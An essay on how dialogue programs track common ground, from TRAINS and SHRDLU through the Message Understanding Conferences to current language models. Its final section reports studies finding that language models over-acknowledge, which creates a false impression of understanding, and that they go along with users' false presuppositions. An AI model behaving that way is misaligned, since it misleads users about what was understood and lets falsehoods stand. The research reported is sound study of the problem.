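| Request repair | Signals a lack of understanding |
| Request acknowledgement | Asks for a sign of understanding |
| Cancel | Abandons the unit |

The program keeps a state for each unit, which records what the unit still needs before it counts as shared:

| State | What the unit needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | The listener must acknowledge it |
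| 2 | The person who started it must repair it, and the listener must then acknowledge it |
| 3 | The person who started it must acknowledge the listener's change |
| 4 | The listener must repair it, and the person who started it must then acknowledge it |
| F | Nothing, because it is grounded |
| D | Nothing can ground it, so somebody has to start again |

With this method, the program can label "Move the boxcar to Corning" as initiating a unit before the next utterance arrives, and the unit goes into state 1. It stays there if "and load it with oranges" follows and moves to F if "ok" follows. F is only a best guess, since either person can still repair the unit for a while afterwards.

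An acknowledgement in this scheme means understanding, not agreement. If a user proposes sending a train through Corning, the program can understand the proposal and still reject it. Traum, in *Conversational Agency*, argues that a conversational program has to represent mutual beliefs, shared plans and obligations. He was describing TRAINS-93, a Rochester system that discussed railway planning with its user. *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* gives the order in which the TRAINS system decided what to say. If it had no remark already planned, it acknowledged or repaired any utterances that were not yet grounded before turning to proposals that the two sides had not yet agreed on.

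Around 2000, Traum and Staffan Larsson generalised this kind of record into what they called an information state. It typically has a private part, for the program's own plans and beliefs, and a shared part, for agreed facts and open questions. DeVault and Stone, in *Pursuing and Demonstrating Understanding in Dialogue*, explain how such a system changes its record. It analyses each utterance into some content and a function, such as informing, asking or correcting, and the two together determine the update. A rule for repairs might look like this:

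    If    a unit is in state 2
    and   the person who started it repairs it
    then  correct its content and put it in state 1

Designers could change one rule without rewriting the whole program, and could read the record after any turn to find where a conversation had gone wrong.

### The red folder, turn by turn

Suppose a program is the listener in the exchange about the red folder, and that it makes one further remark at the end. Using Traum's acts, its record would develop like this:

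| Turn | Grounding acts | Not yet shared | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: "Ann gave me the red folder." | Initiate unit 1 | Unit 1, state 1: Ann gave folder-1 to the user | Nothing |
| Program: "The one with the contracts?" | Request repair of unit 1 | Unit 1, state 2. Open question: does folder-1 hold the contracts? | Nothing |
| User: "No, she took that one back." | Repair unit 1; initiate unit 2 | Unit 1, state 1. Unit 2, state 1: Ann took back folder-2, with the contracts | Folder-1 does not hold the contracts |
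| Program: "Then I'll ask her for them." | Acknowledge units 1 and 2; initiate unit 3 | Unit 3, state 1: the program will ask Ann | The user has folder-1. Ann has folder-2 and the contracts |

In the third turn, the "no" goes directly into the shared column because Traum suspected that answers need no acknowledgement. The rest of the sentence is new information, so it is not added until it is acknowledged. The program's last remark is strong evidence that unit 2 was understood, because nobody would ask Ann for the contracts without having understood that she has them. It is much weaker evidence about the red folder, which it does not mention. Traum's scheme has only one degree of acknowledgement, so both units move to F.

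The record also simplifies the second turn. The program's question about the contracts shows that it has understood that Ann gave the user a folder, but the record puts all of unit 1 on hold. Traum saw this problem and suggested splitting a unit when the listener has understood only part of it. He also noticed that such a question can be two acts at once. If the user had answered "yes", the question would in effect have been an acknowledgement with a request for confirmation, and only the "no" makes it a request for repair. *Conversational Grounding* (2024) reports that intonation often distinguishes these acts, but a program that reads typed text has no access to it.

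DeVault and Stone describe a model by Matthew Purver that does not wait for acknowledgements. Each utterance enters the common ground at once, and a clarification question takes it out again. Purver's model would add Ann's gift after the first turn, remove it after the second and restore it after the third. It would end up with the same facts as Traum's. But if the telephone line had gone dead after the third turn, only Purver's record would have listed the location of the contracts as shared.

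### A world of blocks

SHRDLU, the best-known early conversation program, worked without any of this. Winograd wrote it at MIT, and it controlled a simulated robot arm that moved toy blocks, pyramids and a box on a table. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* describes it as a system that "answers questions, executes commands, and accepts information" in ordinary English. When a user asked it to grasp the pyramid and there were several, it replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. It kept a history of what it had done, so it could explain that it had moved one block to clear another. A user could also teach it a new word, such as "steeple" for a certain kind of stack, then ask it to build one.

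SHRDLU could do this because its world was closed. Its database held everything the user could usefully talk about, apart from new words and a few facts such as who owned a block. Clark and Marshall point out that the person giving the orders knows what the robot knows, and that the program cannot represent the possibility that the person doesn't. The difference between private and shared facts, which causes the problems in the Roxy example, therefore hardly arises. Halpern and Moses describe a similar case among computers. If several processors draw all their knowledge from one common memory, whatever one of them knows is automatically common knowledge.

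SHRDLU is famous for a long sample dialogue. The dialogue shows that the parts of the program worked together impressively on its small subject, but not how often the program would have worked for someone who had never seen it.

### TRAINS-95

Allen's group at Rochester tested a program called TRAINS-95 on new users. It showed a map of cities and trains, and the user and the program had to find efficient routes together by talking or typing. In *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue*, Allen, Miller and colleagues report an experiment with 16 computer science students who had never used the program. The students watched a 2.4-minute tutorial, practised briefly and then did five tasks each, some by speech and some by keyboard. Speech recognition was poor at the time, and the program got about 30 per cent of spoken words wrong.

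Even so, users reached the goal in 73 of the 80 tasks, or 91 per cent. All seven failures came in the 44 spoken tasks, so the success rate was 84 per cent for speech and 100 per cent for typing. But spoken tasks took 68 per cent as long as typed ones, and the routes were about equally good. When the students could choose between speech and typing for the last task, 12 of the 16 chose speech.

The program used stored information about the task to cope with bad input. In one conversation, a user rejected a route by saying, "No. Let's take the train from Detroit to Washington via Cincinnati." The speech recogniser turned "no" into "now" and lost "Cincinnati", so the program first interpreted the sentence as accepting the route and extending it from Detroit. But the current plan had already moved the only train out of Detroit. The program therefore treated the sentence as a correction, took the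 delays it had just reported in two cities as the likely reason, and drew a new route around them. The user accepted the new route and forgot about Cincinnati.

Allen and colleagues deliberately had the program pick one interpretation of an ambiguous utterance and act on it, because they thought it easier for a user to correct a poor plan on the map than to keep explaining a perfect one. The risk was that one side would wrongly treat the two as having agreed, which happened in all seven failures. In four of them, recognition errors led the program to take a rejection for an acceptance. It then treated the user's corrections as extensions, so the train went past its destination. In the other three, the users misunderstood what the program had done and stopped because they thought they had finished.

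These results are good evidence that a narrow conversational system can work, but not that it needs Traum's grounding acts. TRAINS-95 kept a simpler record, a stack of goals with the objects in focus and the progress made on each. Allen and colleagues had also replaced general methods of reasoning about plans with faster ones written for this task, and they admitted that the system's success might reveal little about the general approach. Traum left open whether a program needs an explicit model of grounding or whether its designers could build it to behave properly without one.

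### Intents and slots

Commercial designers mostly did the latter. In the design behind the first generations of voice assistants, an intent is a kind of request that the program can carry out, and its slots are the details it needs. If a user says "Wake me at seven", the program might produce:

    intent: set_alarm
    time:   7:00
    day:    (empty)

The designers write a question for each required slot, such as "For which day?", or choose a default value. The program then confirms the result, and if the user says "No, eight", it overwrites the slot. Its record of common ground is little more than which slots are full and which the user has confirmed. The user's goal stays the same throughout, so the program does not need to track competing proposals or work out how topics relate.

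*Dialogos* reports field trials of one such system, which gave Italian train times by telephone. The program interpreted 76 per cent of sentences correctly, although it recognised only 61 per cent of words correctly. If it could not make out the date, it defaulted to tomorrow. Callers held several conversations with it, and the share that failed through the system's fault was 12.5 per cent in the first, 10.3 per cent in the second and 16.8 per cent in the third. Callers made fewer errors each time, but in the third conversation some asked about cities that weren't in the database.

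Slot-filling lasted because it let companies concentrate on recognising a few kinds of phrase very reliably, and they could sell a device that sets alarms without solving the general problem. Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*, wrote that almost all commercial dialogue systems still seemed to have designs that predated deep learning, the method behind today's language models. This has since changed. Amazon introduced Alexa+, a version of its assistant built around language models, in February 2025. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that a new version of Siri would be based on Google's Gemini models. A language model can interpret far more kinds of request than a list of intents allows. But to set an alarm, it still has to give an ordinary program a time and a day, so assistants still use slots when they carry out a request.

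### Where the record breaks

Outside a fixed task, a record of this kind has several problems. One is that designers often don't know what a user's reply has added to it. DeVault and Stone built COREF, a program that plays a game in which one player describes coloured shapes and the other, who cannot see the first player's screen, adds them to a scene. In one game COREF asked for "the blue circle", and the user typed "ok". This could mean that the user had understood the description or had already added the circle. A record with a single entry could hold only one of these meanings. COREF kept both versions of the conversation, gave each a probability, and asked, "did you add it?", which made sense in either case. After the user said yes, COREF could continue without determining what "ok" had meant.

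The same object can have many descriptions. DeVault and Stone quote a conversation in which one speaker describes an abstract figure as a person who seems to be carrying something that sticks out to the left, like an upside-down hat. The listener suggests "the guy that's pointing to the left again", and the speaker gladly adopts it. A designer could not have listed these descriptions beforehand as properties of the figure. A program would have to detect the resemblance, link both descriptions to one object and record which one the speakers settled on.

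The meaning of ordinary words can shift too. In another of their examples, someone selling a house asks who "evaluates" the property. The other person answers that the building society's surveyor does, which is right if the question is about a mortgage. But the seller wanted to know who decides the asking price. Until the answer arrived, neither had any reason to suspect that they were using the word differently. DeVault and Stone note that records that add entries turn by turn handle such late discoveries badly, because the program has to reinterpret entries it has already recorded as understood. They favour keeping several interpretations with probabilities, as COREF does, which works as long as the right one is among them.

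Some failures begin earlier, when the user gets no evidence of what the computer has done. *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) describes a man who tries to copy two reports into a folder called "public", which he has forgotten to create. The computer copies the first report into a new *file* called "public", then overwrites it with the second. Both times it displays only a prompt for the next command, so he thinks the reports are in the folder. Brennan argues that people find graphical interfaces easier because these show the objects and the result of each action immediately. With one, the man would have seen that there was no folder. The map in TRAINS-95 similarly let users see a wrong route even when they couldn't tell which word the program had misrecognized.

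Users also have to find out what a program can talk about. People adjust their language to a child or a foreigner once they notice what the other understands. Benotti and Blackburn complain that designers often hide a program's limits, for instance by letting it use words it cannot understand. The user then overestimates how much they have in common with the program and moves on to a topic for which it has no entries.

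### Can understanding be written down in advance?

Some critics thought adding entries could not repair these failures. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed pairs of people as they tried to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she set out what the users said and did beside what the machine could detect. The users talked to each other throughout, but the machine registered only actions such as button presses. It compared these actions with a plan its designers had written, then displayed the next instruction.

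Sometimes the users misunderstood an instruction but did something that happened to fit the plan, so the machine went on and nobody noticed the mistake. At other times they had done everything correctly but took the next instruction as a sign that something was wrong. Suchman concluded that a plan does not control what people do the way a program controls a machine. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but has to respond to the water once in it. In her view, people likewise produce shared understanding on each occasion, using whatever is at hand, and cannot simply retrieve it from what they already knew.

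Winograd came to a similar view of his own earlier work. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores imagine someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes. When the questioner can't find it, the other person explains that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true by any ordinary definition of water, but wrong here because the questioner was thirsty. If the questioner had a different concern, the same answer might have been right. Winograd and Flores argued that no definition can list all such concerns beforehand, because people become aware of most of their assumptions only when something goes wrong.

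They still used symbolic records in The Coordinator, an office program they helped to develop, in which people labelled their messages as requests, promises or counter-offers. The program tracked which requests were still open, much as Traum's program later tracked open units, but users had to understand for themselves what the messages were about. Suchman objected to The Coordinator too, because she thought making people label their intentions was a way of controlling them.

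DeVault and Stone accept much of the critics' description. They expect a user's understanding of a task to differ from the program's model of it, and they do not expect the program to find the right interpretation every time. They therefore make clarification part of the design. In one game, a user asked COREF for "the beige diamond" when there were two. COREF asked whether this meant the solid one, and the user said no, the empty one. After three turns, COREF had identified the diamond the user meant. It asked its human partners 559 questions in all, and most of them helped move the game forward, although it occasionally asked the baffling question "do you mean it?"

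This is a good answer to part of the criticism. Much of Suchman's photocopier trouble arose because the machine could not hear its users or ask them questions, and a program that can ask will catch some of the same mistakes. But COREF could ask about the solid diamond only because its designers had given it the difference between solid and empty, along with about twenty kinds of action and all the shapes on the screen. In the refrigerator example, the questioner can explain, "I meant water to drink." A program can use this correction only if somebody has already written down what makes water drinkable. Otherwise, it can record that the user rejected its answer, but it has no criteria for finding a better one.

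## How tests and funding changed what counted as progress

Until the late 1980s, people who built language programs usually chose the examples that others used to judge the programs. Winograd published a sample dialogue with SHRDLU, and Rieger picked out MEMORY's responses by hand. Chinchor, Lewis and Hirschman wrote in *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems* (1993) that formal evaluation of programs that read text was virtually nonexistent before 1987. Researchers debugged a system on some examples, and nobody then tested it on texts its builders hadn't seen.

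### Stories written to fit the program

Wendy Lehnert, a student of Schank's at Yale, worked on SAM, the program that applied the restaurant script. In *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs*, she recalls how the group prepared it for a 1975 conference at MIT, where Schank was determined to present a working program. SAM then had one script and just enough vocabulary for two or three stories. Nobody had tested its question-answering rules on anything but the questions in the demonstration. The students wrote the stories to suit the program, avoiding events outside the script and sentences the analyser might not handle. SAM's entries for lobsters and hamburgers recorded little more than that both were food.

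Lehnert says that nobody at Yale meant to mislead anyone. SAM was supposed to show that a program could use scripts as a form of memory, and writing down everything people know about restaurants was a question of scale that could be left to a later thesis. A demonstration can show that a method is possible, but not how much work the next hundred stories would take. When Lehnert became a professor, she told her own students the same thing about scale, with growing unease, because programs were no more robust after 5, 10 or 15 years. University researchers had assumed that industry would solve this problem, but nobody was working on it.

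Demonstrations of this sort were still common in 1990. Of the eleven research systems that Butler and colleagues reviewed, two could each read a single text and answer three questions about it. A third read newspaper editorials, but only after someone had removed the parts that its model of argument didn't cover.

### McDermott's renaming test

McDermott (1976), himself an artificial intelligence researcher, sharply criticized the field in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. He wrote that it had always been "on the border of respectability" and made fun of several bad habits. Jocelyn Paine (2009), in a blog post of the same name, notes that he admitted to having them himself.

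McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonic" for a label that describes what a programmer hopes part of a program will do. Programmers who call their main loop UNDERSTAND assume that the program understands, which is what they were supposed to show. In a passage quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), McDermott warned that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself." He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

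Stored knowledge can mislead in the same way. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* repeats McDermott's example of a program that represents happiness as a state of mind:

    IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)
    IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073)

The program can do exactly as much with the second line as with the first, but the second impresses nobody.

The same test works on SAM. If its script contains the rule "after a customer orders a dish, a waiter brings it", replacing the names gives "after G12 does G40 to G7, G15 does G41 to G7". SAM would still fill in the missing steps of a story, so it has an ability, though a smaller one than "understanding stories" suggests. The rule that somebody who receives a thing then has it also still works after renaming. HAPPINESS does badly because no rules in the example use it. Lewis had objected that symbols like these don't explain how language relates to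 the world. McDermott's complaint is more practical, and a programmer can answer it by writing programs that do more.

McDermott also mocked papers that describe an ambitious design and then mention that the author has implemented only a preliminary version. In Paine's summary, the researcher treats listing the faults of version one as equivalent to having written version two. This holds up further research, because other people have little reason to build something that sounds as if it already exists.

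### One hundred unseen texts

A US Navy research centre in San Diego began to test such programs on new material in a series called the Message Understanding Conferences:

| Year | Teams | Unseen texts | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 6 | 2 | None |
| 1989 | 8 | 20, then 5 more | Each team marked its own results |
| 1991 | 15 | 100 | One scoring program for all teams |

The first two rounds used short naval messages. For the third, which the defence research agency DARPA sponsored, the organisers chose news reports about terrorism in Latin America. *A Performance Evaluation of Text Analysis Technologies* (Lehnert and Sundheim, 1991) describes the rules. Twelve teams from industry and three from universities had about six months and 1,300 practice texts with answers. For each terrorist incident in a text, a program had to fill in a form with 18 slots, such as the date, the type of attack,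 the perpetrators and the victims. About half the texts contained no relevant incident, which the program also had to recognise.

Chinchor and colleagues print a television report from Medellín that mentions three attacks. Dynamite thrown at a police station didn't count, because the rules excluded attacks on the police. The answer key has one form for an attack on a bank, which the report mentions only in passing, and another for a bomb in a fast-food restaurant. To complete the second form, a program had to add the 35 people in the restaurant to one injured policeman and enter 36 human targets.

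The main scores were recall and precision. Recall is the share of the answer key that a program finds, and precision is the share of its own answers that are right. If the key contains ten facts and a program gives eight answers, six of them correct, its recall is 60 per cent (6/10) and its precision is 75 per cent (6/8). A program that gives only two answers, both correct, has a precision of 100 per cent but a recall of 20 per cent.

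Lehnert, who by then led the University of Massachusetts team, gives an example from the following year's test. An article about the murder of El Salvador's attorney general had 52 slots to fill. Her team's program gave 42 answers and earned 32 points, for 31 correct answers and two that were half right. Its recall was therefore 62 per cent (32 of 52) and its precision 76 per cent (32 of 42). Eight of the wrong answers came from a form the program had filled in for a threat mentioned near the end of the article. Without that form, precision would have been 94 per cent.

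This was one of its better texts. In 1991 the Massachusetts program had the best combined score for recall and precision of all fifteen. In 1992 one other team did better, and the Massachusetts program's recall over 100 texts was 47 per cent. Teams in the 1991 test had reported that a program might reach 15 per cent by relying on default answers. The Massachusetts program did far better than that, but it still missed more than half of what it was meant to find.

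### What survived from Schank's group

The Massachusetts program descended from the work at Yale. Schank had long argued that linguists paid too much attention to grammatical parsing, and Lehnert saw the 1991 result as the first hard evidence that he was right. Six teams parsed the grammar of each sentence first, five relied on matching word patterns, and four, including hers, let expectations about meaning guide the analysis. She reports that hers was the only program to score highly without elaborate parsing.

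The Massachusetts program's dictionary entries worked much like Riesbeck's. The verb "rob", for example, set up the expectation that its direct object was the victim. The 18-slot form resembled one of the sketchy scripts in FRUMP, DeJong's program for skimming the news wire. But the Massachusetts program didn't translate whole texts into primitive acts or reconstruct why people did things, because the form had no slot for that.

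The program also made mistakes that no person would make. When an article mentioned "the killing of two birds", it recorded a murder, because it had no entry for "bird" and treated the word as a name. Lehnert thought the program understood terrorism about as well as SAM had understood restaurants, although it could handle far more complicated sentences.

Lehnert's team won, but the score didn't show whether its method was better, because the team had also put in 2.25 person-years of work, about twice the average. When a colleague asked Lehnert whether the team had won because it had the best system or because it had worked harder, she couldn't tell him.

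### From 1,500 hours to eight

The test rewarded shallow methods, because a program lost no points for ignoring information that didn't belong on the form. The teams could run the scoring program after every change, so they could see which parts of their systems earned no points. SRI, a research institute in California, had entered a system with a full parser and an inference module in 1991. After seeing the Massachusetts results, its researchers built a simpler program, FASTUS, without either, in a month. They wrote that the Massachusetts team had not done much processing but had been "doing the right processing". FASTUS did about as well as Lehnert's program in 1992.

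Lehnert's own team found a quicker way to write its dictionary. Three skilled people had spent about 1,500 hours on the dictionary for the 1991 test. Ellen Riloff, a graduate student, then wrote AutoSlog, a program that proposed entries based on sentences in the practice texts. Many of the 1,356 proposals were useless, including one that would have labelled the subject of any form of "to be" as a terrorist. A first-year student sorted them in less than eight hours and kept 375. With these, the system performed 95 per cent as well as it had with the handwritten dictionary.

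Some of the entries made little sense outside this subject. One labeled anything that somebody "places" as a weapon in a bombing, which was reliable because people in these texts placed only bombs. After 1,200 texts, AutoSlog was finding only a third as many new entries as at the start. Lenat had hoped for a similar decline with Cyc, though over a far wider range of subjects.

AutoSlog generalised from single sentences and needed a person to check the results, so it was only a step towards statistical learning. But every team had the 1,300 practice texts and the automatic score, which were also what a program needs to learn from examples. In 1991, Lehnert and Sundheim concluded that programs with some language processing still did better than purely statistical ones.

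The change had begun earlier in speech recognition. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) recalls a 1970s DARPA competition in which entrants using hidden Markov models beat those that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Hidden Markov models work out the most probable sequence of sounds or words behind a recording. Sutton writes that statistics then came to dominate all of language processing over several decades.

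### No answer key for conversation

Sundheim (1992), in *Message Understanding*, pointed out that understanding a message, unlike translating one, has no well-defined output. The tests therefore measured fact extraction, which does have one. By McDermott's standard, the name of the conferences was a little wishful. Mitchell makes the same complaint about later tests, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs beat people on tests with names like this, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

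Conversation is harder still to score. If a user says, "Ann gave me the red folder", a program could sensibly reply, "The one with the contracts?", "When?" or "Good, I was looking for it." If the answer key has only one of these, the other two count as wrong. A recorded conversation is also little use for testing later turns, because the user's next line may not fit the program's reply. If that line is "No, she took that one back", it makes no sense after the program has asked "When?"

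Researchers can avoid both problems by having people talk to the program, but they then need new conversations for each version, so no two versions are tested on the same ones. They also need a way to measure success. The testers of TRAINS-95 could count completed routes, but a chat about Ann's folders has no comparable result to count. Open conversation therefore faced much less of the pressure that had reshaped the reading programs. A team also couldn't earn points in the terrorism test by keeping track of common ground, because a news report doesn't show what its readers have accepted.

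### Worse methods or easier measurements

Hand-coded meaning may have declined because the methods were worse than the alternatives, or because tests and funding favored whatever was easy to measure.

There is good evidence that funders mattered. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA, which had the authority and the money, with making shared tests the norm, and argues that this fostered the shift from symbolic methods to machine learning. Lehnert and Sundheim began their report by saying that researchers needed to reassure "ourselves and our program managers" about progress. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, contrast such tests with peer review and citation, which are slow but let a field's idea of progress develop over time and capture far more of it than test scores do.

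*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) also reports their argument that current tests suit deep learning, the training of large neural networks, because researchers can reliably raise its scores by making everything bigger. Several rival methods faded after about 2014, but these were mostly machine-learning methods too, so the tests were not biased against handwritten knowledge in particular. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above scores, adds that a model's rank often depends on the choice of test set, and that chance differences between training runs can be larger than the reported gains. These are serious problems for small improvements, but they can hardly explain the difference between 1,500 hours and eight hours.

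The first evidence that the methods were worse comes from failures unrelated to these conferences. FRUMP understood about a tenth of the news wire at best, and researchers who extracted knowledge from dictionaries were disappointed with the results. Mitchell describes how expert systems proved brittle in the 1980s and how enthusiasm and funding had collapsed by the end of the decade. In 1990 she was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Lehnert says the conferences grew out of government sponsors' increasing preoccupation with whether language programs would scale up. Funders therefore demanded tests partly because the demonstrations had led to so little.

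Tests can also help a method that most researchers dislike. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until it produced striking results on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. And in 1991, Lehnert's program, with its handwritten dictionary, came top in DARPA's own test.

Cyc comes closest to testing the second explanation. It had funding for decades and never had to compete on a public benchmark, yet it did not learn to read. Cyc is only one project, and its builders may have made avoidable mistakes, but its history makes it hard to argue that symbolic methods failed mainly because funders abandoned them or the tests were unfair.

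The first explanation better accounts for why handwritten knowledge never covered open-ended text or talk. Tests and funding help explain what researchers stopped working on. SRI dropped its inference module because the module helped too little in a form-filling contest, but that doesn't show whether a program needs inference to hold a conversation.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton draws a more general conclusion from seventy years of research. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so the methods that can use more of it are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He names two such methods, search and learning. Researchers keep building in their own knowledge instead, because it helps in the short term and is satisfying to do. Progress then levels off, and someone else gets better results with a simpler method and much more computation.

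His examples include chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where a program that combined search with learning from self-play did the same twenty years later. He thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent things like space or objects. They should build in only methods that let a program discover such things for itself.

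Within days, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. Networks that label images work well because people designed them to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the training procedure and label the examples. When they leave out something useful, the network performs worse. One network mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a speed limit sign, an error people avoid because they know stop signs are red. Brooks also objected to the money and electricity required, and noted that chips were no longer improving as fast as they had. He concluded that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including all the human work.

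Much of the history of hand-coded meaning fits Sutton's pattern. Scripts helped Schank's programs immediately, but each new situation needed another script. Lenat's staff wrote knowledge into Cyc by hand for decades, and Cyc still could not take over that work.

But more computing power alone would not have made these programs succeed. Rieger's MEMORY was a kind of search, and a faster machine would mainly have produced more inferences. A chess program can make use of a long search because the rules of chess determine who has won. MEMORY had no comparable test for which of its thousands of inferences were useful. Learning from text provides one, because a program can compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word. The history therefore supports Sutton's claims about learning better than his claims about search.

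AutoSlog partly supports Brooks. Lehnert and Sundheim estimated that preparing good answers for 100 texts takes between two weeks and a month. At that rate, preparing answers for the 1,300 practice texts would take between six months and just over a year, and the famous eight-hour figure doesn't include that work. But fifteen teams shared the work, and the people who wrote the dictionary by hand could learn from the same texts.

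Brooks's point about labels is weaker now, because language models learn to predict the next word from text that nobody has to label. Despite his doubts about cost, companies have trained ever larger models, which have kept improving. It would still be useful to know the total cost he asked for. A fair comparison would set the work that went into Cyc against everything that goes into a language model, including the labour of the people who wrote its training text, and it isn't obvious how to price that.

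Explicit structure may still be useful in a program that has learned from text. The methods that won in Sutton's account replaced handwritten knowledge about the world, such as what waiters do or how vocal tracts work. A record of what one user has accepted is different, because no researcher could have written it before the conversation took place.

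## Language models, and which explicit records of common ground help them

A language model carries on a conversation without any symbolic record of it. A program splits the conversation so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then adjusts these numbers based on the earlier tokens. By the last layer, the numbers for "one" in "she took that one back" can reflect the red folder, the contracts and the question about them. The model uses the last token's numbers to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Between turns the model keeps only this text, so any common ground it has with a user must come from the text or from its training.

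The numbers come from training rather than being written by hand. The model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, and a procedure adjusts the model slightly after each batch of predictions. Similarity of meaning becomes a matter of degree. The numbers for "sting" can be close to those for "bite" in a sentence about bees and far from them in one about fraud. Schank had to choose between one representation for both verbs and two separate ones, but a language model can treat them as alike for one question and different for the next.

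### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge. He named it after Winograd, who had published the best-known example in 1972. In it, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either fear or advocate violence. Lenat's sentence about the police is a variant of this example.

Every item in the challenge works this way. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, because it is the same in both versions. Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern also tried to choose sentences that a program couldn't resolve by counting which words occur together. They expected that a program would need knowledge of the world to do well.

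The best entry in a public contest in 2016 got 58 per cent of the answers right. By 2019 a neural network had reached 90 per cent on the standard collection of 273 sentences. It had learned from general text and then from thousands of similar sentences, without hand-coded rules about things such as suitcases. Some of this success came from shortcuts. When researchers wrote a much larger collection and removed sentences that word associations gave away, the same kind of network got 79 per cent, against 94 per cent for people. GPT-4 closed most of that gap in 2023, scoring 87.5 per cent on the same collection.

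The Winograd Schema Challenge tests communal common ground, which is what English speakers expect one another to know about things like trophies and suitcases. Lenat's staff spent decades writing such knowledge down, and language models learned a usable amount of it from text. The challenge doesn't test whether a program can find out what a particular speaker means, because each item is self-contained and there is nobody to ask.

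Training might still have produced a fixed set of meaning units that nobody wrote. Researchers look for such units with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Many items match something recognisable, which raised the hope that the list was the model's own vocabulary, but two results from 2025 count against this. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues found that longer lists contain items that shorter ones miss, and that single items can often be split further. One item for Einstein was split into items for scientists, Germany and fame. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and in one large case only about 30 per cent of the items matched. A model may have fixed units that this method misses. But the items found so far depend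 on the length of the list and the random starting point, so these lists are no better candidates for the one correct set than those Wilks and Schank wrote.

### Models that presume they have understood

Personal common ground is harder to get from training text, because two people have to build it as they talk. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 300 recorded conversations in which one person was a teacher, an emotional supporter or a persuader. At each of that person's turns, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write its own reply to the conversation so far. They counted three kinds of grounding act in the replies: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. On average, the model's replies were 77.5 per cent less likely than the human replies to contain one.

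In one lesson, a student claimed to be the leader of the class, like a president or a mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 congratulated the student instead. In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked a clarifying question in 3 per cent of their turns, and GPT-3.5 never did. A prompt meant to correct the problem raised follow-up questions to 42 per cent of turns, above the human rate of 28 per cent, but raised clarifying questions to only about 1 per cent. Shaikh and colleagues traced part of the gap to preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. People may well rate a full answer above a question.

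These models are now old, but later studies found related problems. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined real chat logs and found that users did most of the grounding. Models clarified much less than people but acknowledged too much, which gave a false impression of understanding. This seems to contradict the earlier result on acknowledgements, probably because the earlier study counted only turns that did nothing except acknowledge, while assistants tend to open a long answer with something like "That's wonderful to hear!"

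Models can also accept false presuppositions. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked questions about German political parties that presupposed a falsehood. One, for example, asked whether voters resented a party's opposition to border controls, when the party supports them. GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 38.1 per cent of its answers and went along with it in 41.4 per cent, and the rest were unclear. Ignorance explains only some of this. GPT-4o answered each loaded question three times, and even on claims where it had answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the falsehood all three times for only about half of the loaded questions. In Stalnaker's terms, when the model went along with a falsehood, it let the user's presupposition into the common ground.

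### Twelve baskets

A stricter test is whether partners get better at understanding each other. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. A director described 12 pictures of baskets, and a matcher had to put them in the same order. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets. Few baskets have an obvious name, so partners had to agree on names, such as "scary rodent" for one human pair.

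Human pairs placed about 80 per cent of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90 per cent in the fourth, and used fewer words each time. When GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher, accuracy started at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 points a round. It sometimes described baskets in the wrong order, or added new details to a description that had already worked. Pairs of GPT-5.2 models started well and also declined, but this depended on a setting. The main experiment had switched off the model's reasoning, the text that it writes for itself before answering, so that it would reply quickly. Zeng and colleagues then tried a few pairs with reasoning on:

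| GPT-5.2 paired with itself | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Low reasoning | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium reasoning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High reasoning | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground in the lower rows, because accuracy does not rise steadily. That seems too harsh, since one basket changes accuracy by about 8 points and a pair that starts at 92 per cent can hardly improve. Each of these rows has at most two pairs, too few to show that reasoning prevents the decline, but the results do make it doubtful that every such model must get worse.

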